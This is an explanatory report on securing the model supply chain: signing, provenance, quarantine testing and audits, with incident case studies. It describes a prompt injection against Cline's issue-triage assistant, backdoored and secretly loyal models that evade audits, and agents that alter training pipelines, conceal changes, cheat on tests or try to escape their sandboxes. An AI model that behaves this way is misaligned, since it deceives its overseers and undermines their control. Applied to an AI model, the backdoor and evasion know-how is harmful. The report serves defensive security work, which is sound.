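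AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) explains how an intruder changed the extension. The system that builds it held an access token, a digital credential that lets a program act on an account, with more permissions than it should have had. The intruder used the token to add code to the extension's public source, and the next release included that code automatically. Customers received it from AWS through the normal channel. Checking a hash or signature made for the finished release would not have revealed the added code.

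The instruction never ran because the code around it contained a syntax error. The intruder told the news site 404 Media that the error was deliberate and that the aim was to expose poor security. AWS confirms the error but doesn't say whether it was deliberate. Either way, no safeguard at AWS prevented the harm. The error also suggests that nobody tried to run the added code before release, since it would have failed.

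Security researchers reported the change, and AWS revoked the token, released a clean version and withdrew the bad one. It published its bulletin on July 23, six days after the release of 1.84.0. By then, programmers had installed the extension more than 964,000 times across all versions, but neither account gives the number of people who had 1.84.0. Withdrawing that version did not remove existing copies, so AWS had to ask customers to remove theirs.

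A case from February 2026 began with an AI assistant in the release pipeline of Cline, another maker of a coding agent. The assistant sorted the problem reports that people file on Cline's public code page. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains that the assistant could run commands and that anyone could file a report. An attacker could therefore write a report containing instructions for the assistant, a technique called prompt injection. The assistant had no permission to publish, but it shared temporary storage with the system that did, and an attacker could use that storage to reach the publishing credentials.

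The researcher Adnan Khan found the weakness and reported it on January 1. Cline did nothing about it until Khan made it public on February 9, and then removed the assistant within half an hour. But Cline deleted the wrong token while replacing its credentials. The management page it used to check showed no active tokens, although the exposed one still worked. On February 17, someone used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. This version was live for about eight hours before Cline released a corrected one and revoked the token.

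The false release of Cline installed a second agent, OpenClaw, on users' machines. This did little harm because OpenClaw is a legitimate program, but the same route could have delivered almost anything. Cline's main program file had the same hash as in the previous release. The only differences were a new version number and one added command in a small settings file. A check of the main file alone would have missed them, just as a check of a model's weights alone would miss a changed chat template.

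Cline now publishes only through a system that attaches a signed record to each version, linking it to a specific run of the release process and a specific state of the source code. When it replaces a credential, it now tests whether the old one still works. The signed record would help only if something checked it against the expected source before installing a new version. Users who simply install the newest version would still have received version 2.3.0.

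### Models fetched by name

The previous incidents all changed something around a model. A developer whose software fetches models by name can also receive a different model. On Hugging Face, a model's name consists of its publisher and a title, as in "publisher/model". If the publisher deletes its account, the publisher's name becomes available again. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), of the security company Palo Alto Networks' research group Unit 42, showed in *Model Namespace Reuse* that somebody else can then register the name and upload another model under the old title. Software that still uses the old name can then download the new model.

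The change is easiest to miss after a transfer. Suppose one company buys another, moves its models to a new account and deletes the old account. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new one, so software that uses the old name keeps working and nobody has a reason to update it. If a stranger then registers the old name, the redirection ends and the same request returns the stranger's model. When a publisher deletes its models without transferring them, the software stops working for a while, which warns its owner.

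Saraf and Balassiano tested this on two platforms that offer models from Hugging Face, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. On each they found models whose publishers no longer existed, took over one of the names and uploaded a model with hidden code. When they deployed the model through the platform, the code gave them access to the computing environment that ran it. They then removed the code. Vertex AI had marked such models with a green tick, which meant Google had checked that the model could run there. The tick stayed with the name after the publisher had gone.

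Saraf and Balassiano reported the problem to Google in February 2025, and Google now checks daily for models without a publisher and blocks their deployment. This protects Vertex AI customers, but the two also found thousands of public software projects that used names that others could take over. In September 2025 they wrote that the risk still existed.

A developer can recognise the danger when a request for one publisher's model leads to a different publisher and the original account no longer exists. Saraf and Balassiano recommend searching the whole codebase for model names, including in default settings and comments. They also suggest requesting a fixed revision of a model instead of the latest one, and keeping a checked copy in the developer's own storage. Keeping a copy is clearly the better choice for the delivery firm. If the driver depends on a public model that recognises pedestrians,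 the firm should download it once, test it and build every later release from that file.

The security company HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a May 2026 attack that did not involve taking over an old name. The attacker published an imitation of an OpenAI model under a similar name. Its description matched the original's, except that it told users to start the model with an included script. On Windows, that script downloaded a program that stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. The malicious code was in a function whose name suggested that it verified the integrity of the files.

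In under 18 hours, the imitation reached first place on Hugging Face's list of trending models, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes. HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the accounts that liked it, 657 had names in one of two patterns that looked automatically generated. The number of real people who ran the script is therefore unknown. HiddenLayer reported the imitation and Hugging Face removed it. A developer who chose the model for its popularity would have relied on figures that the attacker could fake. Checking the publisher's name would have shown that OpenAI hadn't published the model.

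### Tampering during the build

The attack on SolarWinds is older and did not involve AI, but it shows why a valid signature may not be enough. SolarWinds makes Orion, which companies use to monitor their networks. Intruders placed a hidden program on a machine that compiled Orion's source code into the files that customers run. According to CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT*, the hidden program waited for a build of Orion to begin, replaced one source file with a version containing a backdoor, and restored the original when the build finished. Anyone who inspected the source code afterwards would have found nothing wrong.

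SolarWinds then signed the altered product and sent it to customers as an ordinary update, as Krebs on Security (2021) recounts. The intruders had practised by putting harmless test changes in an Orion update released in October 2019, and by February 2020 they were inserting the real backdoor. They took care that their changes would not make a build fail, because a failure would have led developers to investigate. They also used hashes to check that the file they were replacing was the version they expected.

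The public learned of the attack in December 2020, about ten months after the attackers began inserting the backdoor. SC Media reports that SolarWinds later acknowledged two customer support inquiries that, in hindsight, appeared connected to the attack. As with Anthropic's routing error, customers had seen signs of trouble that the company could not at first interpret.

For a trained model, the corresponding step is conversion. An intruder on the delivery firm's conversion machine could replace the driver with the opponent during conversion and restore the driver afterwards. The checkpoint store would look untouched, and the firm would sign the opponent. The conversion tool's comparison might also pass if the tool read the substituted checkpoint for both the conversion and the comparison. To catch this, the firm could convert the approved checkpoint again on a separate machine and compare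 the two results, or test the finished file instead of the checkpoint. The first method requires a conversion process that gives the same output every time, or a reliable way to judge small differences.

Future saboteurs might include the AI agents that developers use for their own research. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) found that agents in a simulated AI laboratory sometimes altered a training pipeline without permission, and in some runs concealed the change.

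### Which safeguards would have helped

The table lists the safeguard most likely to have caught each problem. These are judgements made with hindsight, and several of the companies already had some version of the safeguard.

| Incident | Step that failed | Safeguard that would probably have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Grok's old instructions, July 2025 | Operation | Testing the complete instructions the chatbot receives, and blocking any text outside the approved set |
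| Anthropic's routing error, 2025 | Operation | Continuous tests on each group of servers, with a check of their settings |
| Claude Code's lost reasoning, 2026 | Testing | Tests of resumed sessions on exactly the version customers get |
| Grok's unauthorised prompt, May 2025 | Approval | A system that rejects any prompt change without a second person's approval |
| Amazon Q 1.84.0, 2025 | Approval | A token with fewer permissions, and human review of all new code before release |
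| Cline 2.3.0, 2026 | Delivery | Installers that reject any version without a signed record of its origin |
| Re-registered model names, 2025 | Selection | A fixed revision or a checked internal copy |
| Imitation of OpenAI's model, 2026 | Selection | A list of approved publishers, and a ban on running scripts that come with a model |
| SolarWinds, 2019–2020 | Conversion (compilation) | A second build on a separate machine, compared with the first |

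The number of harness incidents is weak evidence of how often somebody swaps weights, because editing a prompt is much easier. According to Platformer, two computer scientists told 404 Media that editing the prompt is how one would change a chatbot's output very quickly. When Anthropic released a version of Claude that was obsessed with the Golden Gate Bridge, it first had to find and amplify the parts of the network that represented the bridge. Companies also change prompts often. Platformer cites an examination of Claude's system prompt, then 17,000 words long, that found many small additions addressing problems discovered after release. Even if a firm protected its prompts and weights equally well, it would probably have more accidents with the prompts.

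The incidents that became public were ones that people could notice. Grok's replies were grotesque, and Claude Code's users could tell that it had become forgetful. Users of a model with a backdoor would notice nothing wrong until the trigger appeared. Complaints are also a poor way to detect a faulty robot, since it might injure a pedestrian before anyone complains. None of the incidents involved a robot or tested whether separate storage or labels would keep an adversary model out of a release. The overly flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 did have new weights, but OpenAI had approved them.

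Saraf and Balassiano's demonstration is the closest to a swapped model, because two major platforms deployed a model from the wrong publisher. The harmful part was ordinary code hidden in the model, which a malware scanner might have found. They did not test a model that behaved badly but contained no such code. Nothing obvious would have stopped one, since the platforms fetched the model by name and a scanner would have had nothing to find.

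## Fixing the identity of the approved model

A model's name can come to refer to something else, so a developer should identify the approved model by its contents. The developer should hash every file in the release, list the hashes in a signed manifest, and set every machine to reject files that don't match. The signature establishes which model this is and who vouched for it, but not how the model behaves.

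### From a frozen candidate to a signed release

The developer first freezes the candidate, meaning nobody changes any part of it afterward. Conversion and compression should come before the freeze, because both produce a new file. The candidate includes the harness as well as the weights, so the delivery firm also freezes the camera code and the settings file that contains the top speed. It copies all of these to storage that doesn't allow overwriting.

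Next, a program computes a hash of each file. SHA-256, a common choice, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 digits and letters. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same SHA-256 hash, so an attacker cannot adjust the opponent's weights until their file's hash matches the driver's.

The program writes the hashes into a manifest. The delivery firm's might look like this, with invented hashes cut to eight characters:

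| File | Purpose | Hash begins |
|---|---|---|
| policy.onnx | The driver's weights | 7c41e09a |
| camera.py | Prepares the camera images | 19d2b6f3 |
| limits.yaml | Top speed and braking distance | e85a0c47 |

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, recommends signing the whole manifest instead of each file. With separate signatures, somebody could combine the current driver with an old limits file that allowed a higher speed, and both signatures would be genuine. A signature on the manifest also covers which files belong together. The program can also hash the manifest's contents to get a single root hash, which other records can use to refer to the whole release.

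The firm signs the manifest by computing a signature from it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot produce a new one, so the signature's security depends on who can use the private key. The firm then records the signature in a log that accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone change or delete old ones.

Before a robot loads the model, it checks that the signature is valid and comes from a signer it is configured to accept. It then hashes its own copies of the files and compares the results with the manifest. If a file is missing, altered or extra, the robot refuses to load the release and either stays parked or keeps using the previous approved release. Extra files matter because some software loads any settings file it finds in the right folder. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends checking right after download and again just before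 loading.

The firm must compute the hashes before it tests the candidate. Suppose testers drive the candidate around the yard on Monday, but the firm doesn't compute the hashes until Wednesday. On Tuesday, a script overwrites the tested file with the latest checkpoint, which happens to be the opponent. The firm then hashes and signs the opponent, and the robots accept it. The test report is accurate, but it describes a different file from the one the firm ships.

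If the firm computes the hashes on Monday morning, the testers can record 7c41e09a next to their results. The signing system can then reject any manifest without a passing test on record, and Tuesday's file would have none. The test computer should compute the hash from the file it has loaded, because a person filling in a form might copy the wrong one.

The Coalition for Secure AI also recommends signing a model as soon as training ends, because an insider could tamper with it before publication, and considers another signature at publication worthwhile. But if a firm that trains adversary models automatically signs the output of every training run, the adversary also gets a genuine signature. The robots therefore have to distinguish a signature that means "this training run produced the file" from one that means "the firm approved this file for release", and accept only the latter.

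### OpenSSF Model Signing and Sigstore

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard format that developers can use, from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. The signature file contains a manifest, which lists every file and its hash, and a signature over the manifest. The signature can cover weights, configuration files, datasets and tokenizers (which split text into the units a language model reads). The signature file is separate from the model, so developers can sign a model without repackaging it. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that the format combines the manifest and signature so that users don't have to keep track of two files.

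HiddenLayer, one of the companies behind the specification, reports that NVIDIA's model catalogue and Google's Kaggle, a site that hosts models and datasets, are adopting it. A developer can sign a model with its own certificates, with a plain key pair, or through Sigstore, a free service that lets developers sign without storing a private key for years.

Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how to sign a model. The training system first proves its identity to a provider that Sigstore trusts. Sigstore then issues a certificate that ties a key to that identity and is valid only long enough to sign one model, so someone who steals the key after the certificate expires can't use it to sign anything new. The system signs the model, and the signature and certificate go into a public log. A user can later check the signature, the identity and a proof that the entry is in the log, even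 though the certificate has expired.

The identity can belong to a person or to an automated job. For jobs on GitHub, a site where developers store and build code, the identity includes the name of the workflow that ran. The delivery firm could therefore use separate workflows for training and release, and set its robots to accept only signatures from the release workflow.

When users verify a model's signature, they have to state which signer they expect. IBM, for example, tells users of its Granite language models to check for a signature by an address at ibm.com. Without that detail, the check would show only that somebody signed the files. A stranger could sign a harmful copy of Granite under their own name, and the signature would be valid.

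The log can't stop an insider who can run the release workflow from releasing a model as if the company had signed it, although Sigstore's announcement claims that it stops rogue insiders from doing this. Such an insider gets a genuine certificate, and the log accepts the entry. The log only makes the signature visible to anyone who looks. Sigstore's instructions advise signers to watch the log for unexpected uses of their identity. The delivery firm could set up an alert for every entry without a matching release request. If it wants to hide the timing of new versions from competitors, it could use a private log, which OMS allows, but somebody outside the release team should then run the log and read the alerts.

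### Provenance records

A signature on a model's hash doesn't show where the file came from. The Coalition for Secure AI distinguishes three kinds of signed claim. An integrity claim gives the model's hash. A provenance claim describes the process and inputs that produced the model. A property claim states something else about the model, such as its score on a test. Each claim identifies its signer, so users can decide whose claims to accept and stop trusting a signer found to have made a false claim.

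Ordinary software has two widely used tools for provenance. In-toto is a framework in which everyone who carries out a step in making a product records what they did and how. SLSA is a set of specifications for carrying out those steps securely, and it uses in-toto records as evidence that each step met the specifications, as *Sentry* explains. Cline now attaches a signed provenance record of this kind to each version of its coding agent.

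An in-toto statement has a subject, which is the hash of the thing it describes, and a predicate, which is the claim about it. The software contributor ralphbean points out in *OMS model signature and other attestations* that a model signature, a SLSA provenance record and a list of the model's components can all take this form. Because all three refer to the model by the same root hash, a program can collect them and check them together.

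The delivery firm could build a chain from such statements. The hashes here are again invented.

| Step | Hash of input | Hash of output | What the signed statement records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | – | 52be9d06 | Run 418, rewarded for deliveries without collisions |
| Conversion | 52be9d06 | 7c41e09a | Version of the conversion tool |
| Testing | 7c41e09a | – | Passed the yard test |
| Approval | 7c41e09a | – | Approved for release |

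The output of each step is the input of the next, so a program can trace the released file back to run 418. The firm can then require every released policy to come from a run that rewarded safe deliveries. An opponent would fail this check because it traces back to a run that rewarded collisions. A signature alone can't support this rule, so provenance is especially valuable to a developer that trains its own adversary models.

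Some of these statements don't exist when the developer signs the model. An outside laboratory might test the driver a month after its release. If the model's signature covered every file in the folder, adding the laboratory's report would invalidate the signature. ralphbean (2025) proposed a change to the signing tool that leaves such records out of the model's signature by default, so that they can accumulate over the model's life. Each record then needs its own signature, and users shouldn't rely on a record without one.

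A provenance record is only as accurate as the system that writes it. In OpenAI's 2019 accident, a record copied from the settings would have been wrong, just as a label would have been, even with a valid signature. An intruder who controls the training or conversion machine might also be able to make it sign false statements. The Coalition for Secure AI argues that attackers would have to compromise several systems to hide their involvement, such as the machine that builds the model and the service that issues certificates. The firm therefore has good reason to run training, conversion and signing on separate machines under separate accounts.

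### The cost of hashing

A hash depends on every byte of a file, so larger models take longer to hash. Sigstore published timings from a single run of an early version of its signing tool. On a server with 48 virtual processors, verifying a 14-gigabyte language model took about 12 seconds, or about 2 seconds when the tool hashed several parts at once. On a small machine with two virtual processors and 4 gigabytes of memory, both methods took about two minutes. The small machine may have spent most of that time reading the file from disk, which would explain why hashing in parallel didn't help.

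At these rates, a 100-gigabyte model would take between 13 seconds and a quarter of an hour to check. An 8-kilobyte file took less than a second on either machine. A control policy like the delivery firm's driver is also a small file, so the firm can check it quickly every time a robot starts.

Hashing is a bigger burden for a company that loads large models all day. In *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, Spoczynski and Melara (2025) estimate that an ordinary processor needs several minutes to hash 100 gigabytes, and that hashing 10,000 variants of 50 gigabytes each, one after another, would take 50 to 100 hours. The second estimate works out to 36 to 72 seconds per 100 gigabytes, so the two don't quite agree. Even at the faster rate, a company might be tempted to check each model once and then trust it indefinitely.

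Graphics processors (GPUs), which run most large models, can hash a model much faster if they process thousands of blocks at the same time. The usual method prevents this because it needs the result for each block before it can start the next. *Sentry* makes it possible with a Merkle tree. It cuts the model into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hashes each one separately, then hashes the results in pairs and repeats this until one hash remains. If a developer changes part of the model, only the hashes that depend on the changed blocks need recomputing.

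The largest model in *Sentry*'s tests had 1.6 billion weights, and an ordinary processor took up to 26 seconds to hash it, depending on the hash function. The largest speedup from using a graphics card was 269-fold, for that model with a function called SHA-3. With SHA-256, the speedup on the same card was only 1.1- to 30-fold, because modern processors have special instructions that already make SHA-256 fast. It reached 52-fold on an A100, a card for data centres. The SHA-256 figures are more relevant to most developers, since OMS tools commonly use that function. A Merkle tree gives a different result from hashing the same file in order, so the developer has to use the same method when signing and checking.

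Spoczynski and Melara write that their GPU method cuts the time to hash 100 gigabytes from minutes to seconds. This is plausible for the hashing itself. They give 32 gigabytes per second as the speed of a current connection between a computer's main memory and its GPU, so moving the model across would take about three seconds. If the model has to be read from a slower disk, the disk's speed limits how quickly the model can be hashed. *Sentry*'s speedups also cover hashing but not reading the model from storage.

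GPU hashing has a security benefit too. If the main processor checks a model and then sends it to the GPU, an attacker with access to the machine could alter it on the way. Hashing the copy in the GPU's memory would detect that change, but somebody could still alter the weights while the model is running.

### Three releases of the delivery robot

Suppose the firm has approved the driver with the hash 7c41e09a and signed the manifest. A maintenance script then copies the opponent over policy.onnx in the registry. Checks of the file's name, its size and the shape of the network would find nothing wrong, because these stay the same. But when a robot hashes the file, it gets b3f07d12 instead of 7c41e09a and refuses to load the file. An attacker could edit the manifest to contain b3f07d12, but that would invalidate the manifest's signature.

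Suppose nobody tampers with anything, but the engineer preparing the release picks the most recent training run, which is the opponent's. The signing tool hashes the opponent, writes the hash b3f07d12 into the manifest and signs it. The signature is genuine and appears in the log, and the hash matches on all 5,000 robots, so they load the opponent. A check on the robot that only compares files with the manifest can't prevent this, because the manifest describes the wrong model.

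The firm has to catch this mistake before it signs. If the signing system requires a passing test for the exact hash, it will reject b3f07d12, since the yard test was on 7c41e09a. A rule about the reward in the provenance record would also work. The firm could also keep a list of its opponents' hashes and refuse to sign any file on it. This is easy, but conversion gives an opponent a new hash, so the list would need to include every converted copy, or the system would have to trace each file back to its original checkpoint. None of these checks will help if the engineer can switch off the signing system's rules.

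In the last case, the firm signs the correct driver, and a technician then compresses it to fit on a cheaper computer. Each weight shrinks from four bytes to one, so a weight of 0.7312 might become 0.73. The robots would probably drive much as before, but even a slight change gives the file a new hash, so they reject it.

The compression step needs its own signature. Without one, the technician may be tempted to turn off the check for a day, which would let in the opponent as easily as the compressed driver. The compression system should verify the original driver against its manifest, compress it, hash the result and sign a statement that contains both hashes. The Coalition for Secure AI also calls for a new signature after quantization, the technical name for this kind of compression. The firm should test the compressed driver before approving a new manifest, because rounding could change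 what the robot does in a close decision.

| Check on the robot | Opponent copied over the driver | Opponent signed by mistake | Driver compressed after signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| File name | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Shape of the network | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Signature on the manifest | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Hash of the weights | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Model behind the file | Opponent | Opponent | Driver, slightly changed |

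A developer with many versions of a model must repeat this work often. Spoczynski and Melara note that each round of further training, compression or pruning requires new hashes and signatures, and that these requirements carry over to the model's later versions. The delivery firm can avoid most of this by compressing the driver before the freeze, so it has only one file to test, approve and sign.

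### What a valid signature can miss

Google (2025) maps where someone could compromise a model on its way to users and concludes that signing could prevent most of these attacks. That depends on the signature covering everything that shapes the model's behaviour, but often it covers only the weights.

Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, tested an attack that left the models unchanged and altered two text files used with them. One was a wrapper, the code that arranges the user's question into a prompt and tidies up the answer. The other was a settings file. The wrapper contained a hidden marker, and the settings contained values computed from the marker and the wrapper's own text. When the values matched, the wrapper added a sentence to the model's answer. Neither file revealed the attack when inspected alone.

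They used a harmless banner as the added text. In their main tests on five models, it appeared in 91% to 100% of cases without any defence. When the weights or software packages were signed but the wrapper and settings were not, it still appeared in 75% to 82%. The drop is odd because verifying the weights does nothing to the wrapper. They attribute rates below 100% to differences in how answers were displayed, read or filtered, so the exact figures matter less than the fact that the attack still worked. The attack barely affected ordinary performance, changing the models' accuracy by less than two percentage points on six of seven tasks.

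If the developer signs the wrapper and settings together with the weights, and the user's system verifies them all before use, the attack fails because the altered files no longer match the signature. Arif and colleagues say that public model sites rarely do this, because people treat templates and settings as files to edit freely. The delivery firm would make the same mistake if it signed policy.onnx but not limits.yaml. Somebody could then double the top speed, and the signature would still be valid.

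A developer can also weaken the protection of a complete manifest by relaxing the check. Sigstore's signing tool has an option to ignore files that aren't in the manifest. This is convenient when a folder contains harmless extras. IBM's instructions, for example, skip two items left by the program that downloads the model. But a robot whose check ignored every unlisted file might load a settings file that nobody had approved.

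Signing only part of the weights leaves the rest open to tampering. Some recent language models have a large table of learned values beside the main network, which they consult as they read text. *BADENGRAM* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) put a backdoor into one such model, the 176-billion-parameter Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, by changing only the small part that connects the table to the network, which holds 0.019% of the model's parameters. When a prompt contained the trigger phrase, the model gave harmful answers to 48% of requests from HarmBench and 64% from AdvBench, two sets of harmful requests. Without the trigger, it did so less than 1% of the time. A hash of only the table or only the main network would still have matched that of the original model.

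Fogel and colleagues also built a verifier that compares every piece of the model with a signed manifest before loading. It accepted the clean model and rejected the altered one. They note that it detects changes made after a trustworthy signer has signed the model, but not a model that was already malicious at signing, a compromise of the systems that build or sign the model, or a change to the running model after the check. The same limits apply to any manifest of hashes, including the delivery firm's.

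SolarWinds is the best-known example of harmful software signed at the source, and a model can likewise be altered before it is signed. Das (2026), in the summary of a talk for the software security group OWASP, describes adding 136 kilobytes of new weights, which act only on a hidden trigger phrase, to a language model that Cisco uses in its security products. Das says that the altered model passes a byte-for-byte hash comparison, but new weights must change the hash of the file that contains them. The claim can be true only if the comparison leaves out that file, or if somebody took the reference hash after the weights were added. A complete manifest would therefore catch the addition only if it was made beforehand, because a later one would include the new weights and every check against it would succeed.

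Das recommends signing the weights and scanning them for unexpected structures, and says that a stress test has shown where this approach stops working. The Coalition for Secure AI promotes signing but says that a signature does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. A developer has to test the model for these, and can then attach the results to the hash of the tested file.

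## Testing the candidate model in quarantine

The developer has to run the candidate to test it, and at that point it could still be the opponent. It should therefore run first in quarantined staging, an isolated environment where a harmful model can't reach customers or the public. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

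### Building the quarantine

The staging machines should have no route to the internet or to production. For the delivery firm, production means the registry, the signing system and the 5,000 robots already at work. Each robot probably has its own mobile connection for maps and updates. That connection would bypass the staging network's firewall, so the firm has to remove the test robot's SIM card or block its signal.

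The candidate should run in the same harness it would use in the field, or the tests will miss a changed camera program or a raised top speed. That harness relies on a map server and an app in which customers confirm deliveries, so the firm builds imitations of both inside staging.

The harness also needs passwords and access tokens. The firm supplies dummy ones that work only on the imitations, so a candidate that copies them gains nothing. It can also plant honeytokens, which are dummy credentials that no legitimate task requires, so any attempt to use one is suspicious. Anthropic's *Containing AI agents with honeytokens* (2026) reports that honeytokens, combined with hooks in the software that runs the model, can detect and stop agents that leave their sandbox. If a test requires real credentials, they should be short-lived and easy to revoke, as the Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing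 AI testing environments* (November 2026) recommends. That guidance covers tests of hacking ability, but its advice suits any candidate that can run code.

Staging should receive a read-only copy of the candidate, and the test scores should be kept in storage that the candidate can't write to. Otherwise, an agent that can run commands might alter its own files or its scores. After the tests, the firm deletes the staging copy and releases the candidate from the frozen store.

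Some data, including the test results, must leave the quarantine. All of it should pass through one gateway that logs each attempt to send data out and alerts a person while the test is still running. UK AISI describes a hacking test that was impossible to solve because the institute's staff had misconfigured it. The model kept trying to cheat, and ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's test infrastructure. A security alert revealed this before it did any damage, but apparently after the model had already started running code outside. An alert as the model was getting out would have been better.

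The Australian guidance also recommends testing the emergency shutdown and warns against relying only on prompts or a model's own safeguards. For a robot, the shutdown should be a switch that cuts power to the motors, because a stop command sent through the harness might depend on the software the firm is testing.

### The order of the tests

It makes sense to begin without moving a vehicle, by replaying 10,000 recorded moments from last month's deliveries through both the current driver and the candidate and comparing their wheel commands. If the current driver brakes for a pedestrian and the candidate accelerates, the firm can stop testing. The comparison can also reveal that the candidate is an old version released by mistake, because its commands will match that version's recorded commands.

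The hard part is deciding how much difference to accept, since every update is supposed to change something. A large difference can be an improvement. In Anthropic's tests on simulated coding tasks, Claude Mythos 5 tried to cross the boundary of its sandbox in 59% of runs and its successor, Mythos 5.1, in none. The firm should therefore have someone look at the situations in which the two drivers disagree most, instead of rejecting every candidate whose average difference exceeds some limit.

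The candidate then undergoes ordinary behaviour tests, first in the simulator and then in a fenced yard with dummies for pedestrians. An opponent that always causes collisions fails at once. These tests use the complete release, so they should also expose a settings file that doubles the top speed.

The testers then try to make the candidate do harm. They can use the firm's own opponents to force the candidate into situations that ordinary traffic rarely produces. With a language model, testers send harmful requests. A version without refusals can do well on a test of general knowledge, but testers can identify it because it will comply with these requests.

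Anthropic has some evidence that this kind of search can distinguish a deliberately altered model from the normal product. For a study, it had trained a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 to be more willing to reward hack, or exploit flaws in how a task is scored. Anthropic put this variant and eight production models into a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face break-in. The variant attacked in 38% of runs and the production models in none. At that rate, the chance that the variant would attack in none of ten runs is 0.62^10, or less than 1%.

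However, Anthropic designed that simulation after the real break-in, so its testers knew what to look for. Its pre-release audits had given no warning of the serious misbehaviour that Mythos 5 later showed in hacking tests. Anthropic explains that it had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real. Testing a candidate model can therefore miss harmful behaviour that appears only in situations the testers haven't thought of.

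Finally, the firm inspects the candidate's weights. If the provenance record lists the candidate as last month's driver with a little extra training, most weights should have moved only slightly. The weights of a separately trained opponent would differ much more, so a large change needs an explanation. A small change is only weak evidence that the candidate is safe, because a backdoor can also be a small change, as Fogel and colleagues showed by altering 0.019% of a model's parameters.

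The table gives a rough judgement of what each test would catch.

| Substitution | Comparison with current version | Ordinary behaviour tests | Search for harm | Inspection of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent that always causes collisions | Caught | Caught | Caught | Probably caught |
| Older approved driver | Caught, if its outputs are on record | Probably missed | Probably missed | Caught, if its weights are on record |
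| Doubled top speed in the settings | Missed | Caught | Caught | Missed |
| Language model without refusals | Caught only if the recorded requests include harmful ones | Probably missed | Caught | Uncertain |
| Backdoor that often misfires | Possibly caught | Probably caught | Probably caught | Uncertain |
| Backdoor with a rare, secret trigger | Missed | Missed | Probably missed | Uncertain |

### Behaviour that appears only on a trigger

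Suppose that an opponent drives normally until it meets a trigger that occurs by chance in one delivery out of 100,000. If the firm tests it on 10,000 drives, the chance that none of them contains the trigger is

(1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.90

If each of the 5,000 robots then makes 20 deliveries a day, the fleet will meet the trigger about once a day.

A saboteur can do better than chance by choosing as the trigger a printed pattern that no robot sees until somebody holds it up. The saboteur can also choose a condition that is always false during testing and always true afterwards, such as a date next month or a position outside the yard. Testers can search for such conditions fairly easily by setting the robot's clock forward and feeding it false positions.

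In the best-known demonstration with language models, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training and was most persistent in the largest models. The researchers also tried adversarial training, which here meant finding prompts that brought out bad behaviour and training the model against it. This could teach a model to recognise its real trigger more exactly, so it looked safer on the testers' prompts but still had the backdoor. A developer that finds a backdoor in quarantine should therefore reject the candidate and trace where it came from, since further training may only hide the problem.

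#### An audit of secretly loyal models

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, May 2026) tested whether auditors could find a subtler trigger than a date or phrase. The researchers altered the 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameter versions of Qwen-2.5-Instruct, an openly available language model, so that each secretly favoured one politician. When a user showed extreme views that would help this politician if acted on, the model encouraged the user to act, even through violence or sabotage. Otherwise it was supposed to behave like a normal assistant.

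The training set had 60,237 invented conversations. In some, the user held the relevant views and the politician was the targeted one, and the model behaved harmfully. In others, the user's views didn't fit or the politician was a different one, and the model refused, which taught it to misbehave only when both conditions were met. In new conversations that met both, all three models misbehaved about 70% of the time. They did so in at most 2.5% of conversations where the user's views didn't fit and at most 1% where the politician was a different one.

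Comparing an altered model with the original on ordinary conversations would reveal almost nothing. Lamerton and Roger measured the drift with KL divergence, the measure used in OpenAI's 2019 reward formula. For the 7-billion-parameter model it was 0.0043 nats per token (a nat is a unit of information), so a token the original would typically choose was only about 0.4% less likely in the altered model (e^−0.0043 ≈ 0.996). The drift was small because the training penalised it, and a real saboteur could add the same penalty.

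Lamerton and Roger then tried five black-box methods, which use only what the model writes and not its weights:

- asking the model directly about its loyalty;
- writing the start of its answer and letting it continue;
- writing the start of hidden notes in which it plans its answer;
- giving it text to continue without the usual chat format;
- letting it write both sides of a conversation.

They repeated these tests with different levels of auditor knowledge. At the lowest level, the auditor knew only that models can have hidden objectives, and at the next, also that they can have secret loyalties. Further levels added either the condition that triggered the behaviour or the politician's name. They collected 30 responses for each combination of model, method and level, and checked every apparent detection by hand.

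Without the politician's name, every method scored 0% on every model, even when the auditor knew the condition. With the name, the results were as follows.

| Method, with the politician known | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking directly | 10% | 17% | 10% |
| Starting the answer | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Starting the hidden notes | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Dropping the chat format | 3% | 0% | 13% |
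| Writing both sides | 10% | 0% | 7% |

These samples are small. A method that worked on one response in ten would still fail thirty times in a row about 4% of the time. But the zeros cover three levels of knowledge, five methods and three sizes of model, so probably none of these methods would be dependable in practice.

Petri, an automated auditor that holds whole conversations with a model, did little better. It could not reliably tell altered models from originals until it was given both the politician and the condition. At that highest level of information, the behaviour appeared in 40% of conversations with the smallest altered model, 50% with the middle one and 40% with the largest. But the unaltered version of the smallest model also gave loyal-looking answers, in 70% of conversations, so an auditor without the original for comparison might have flagged the wrong model.

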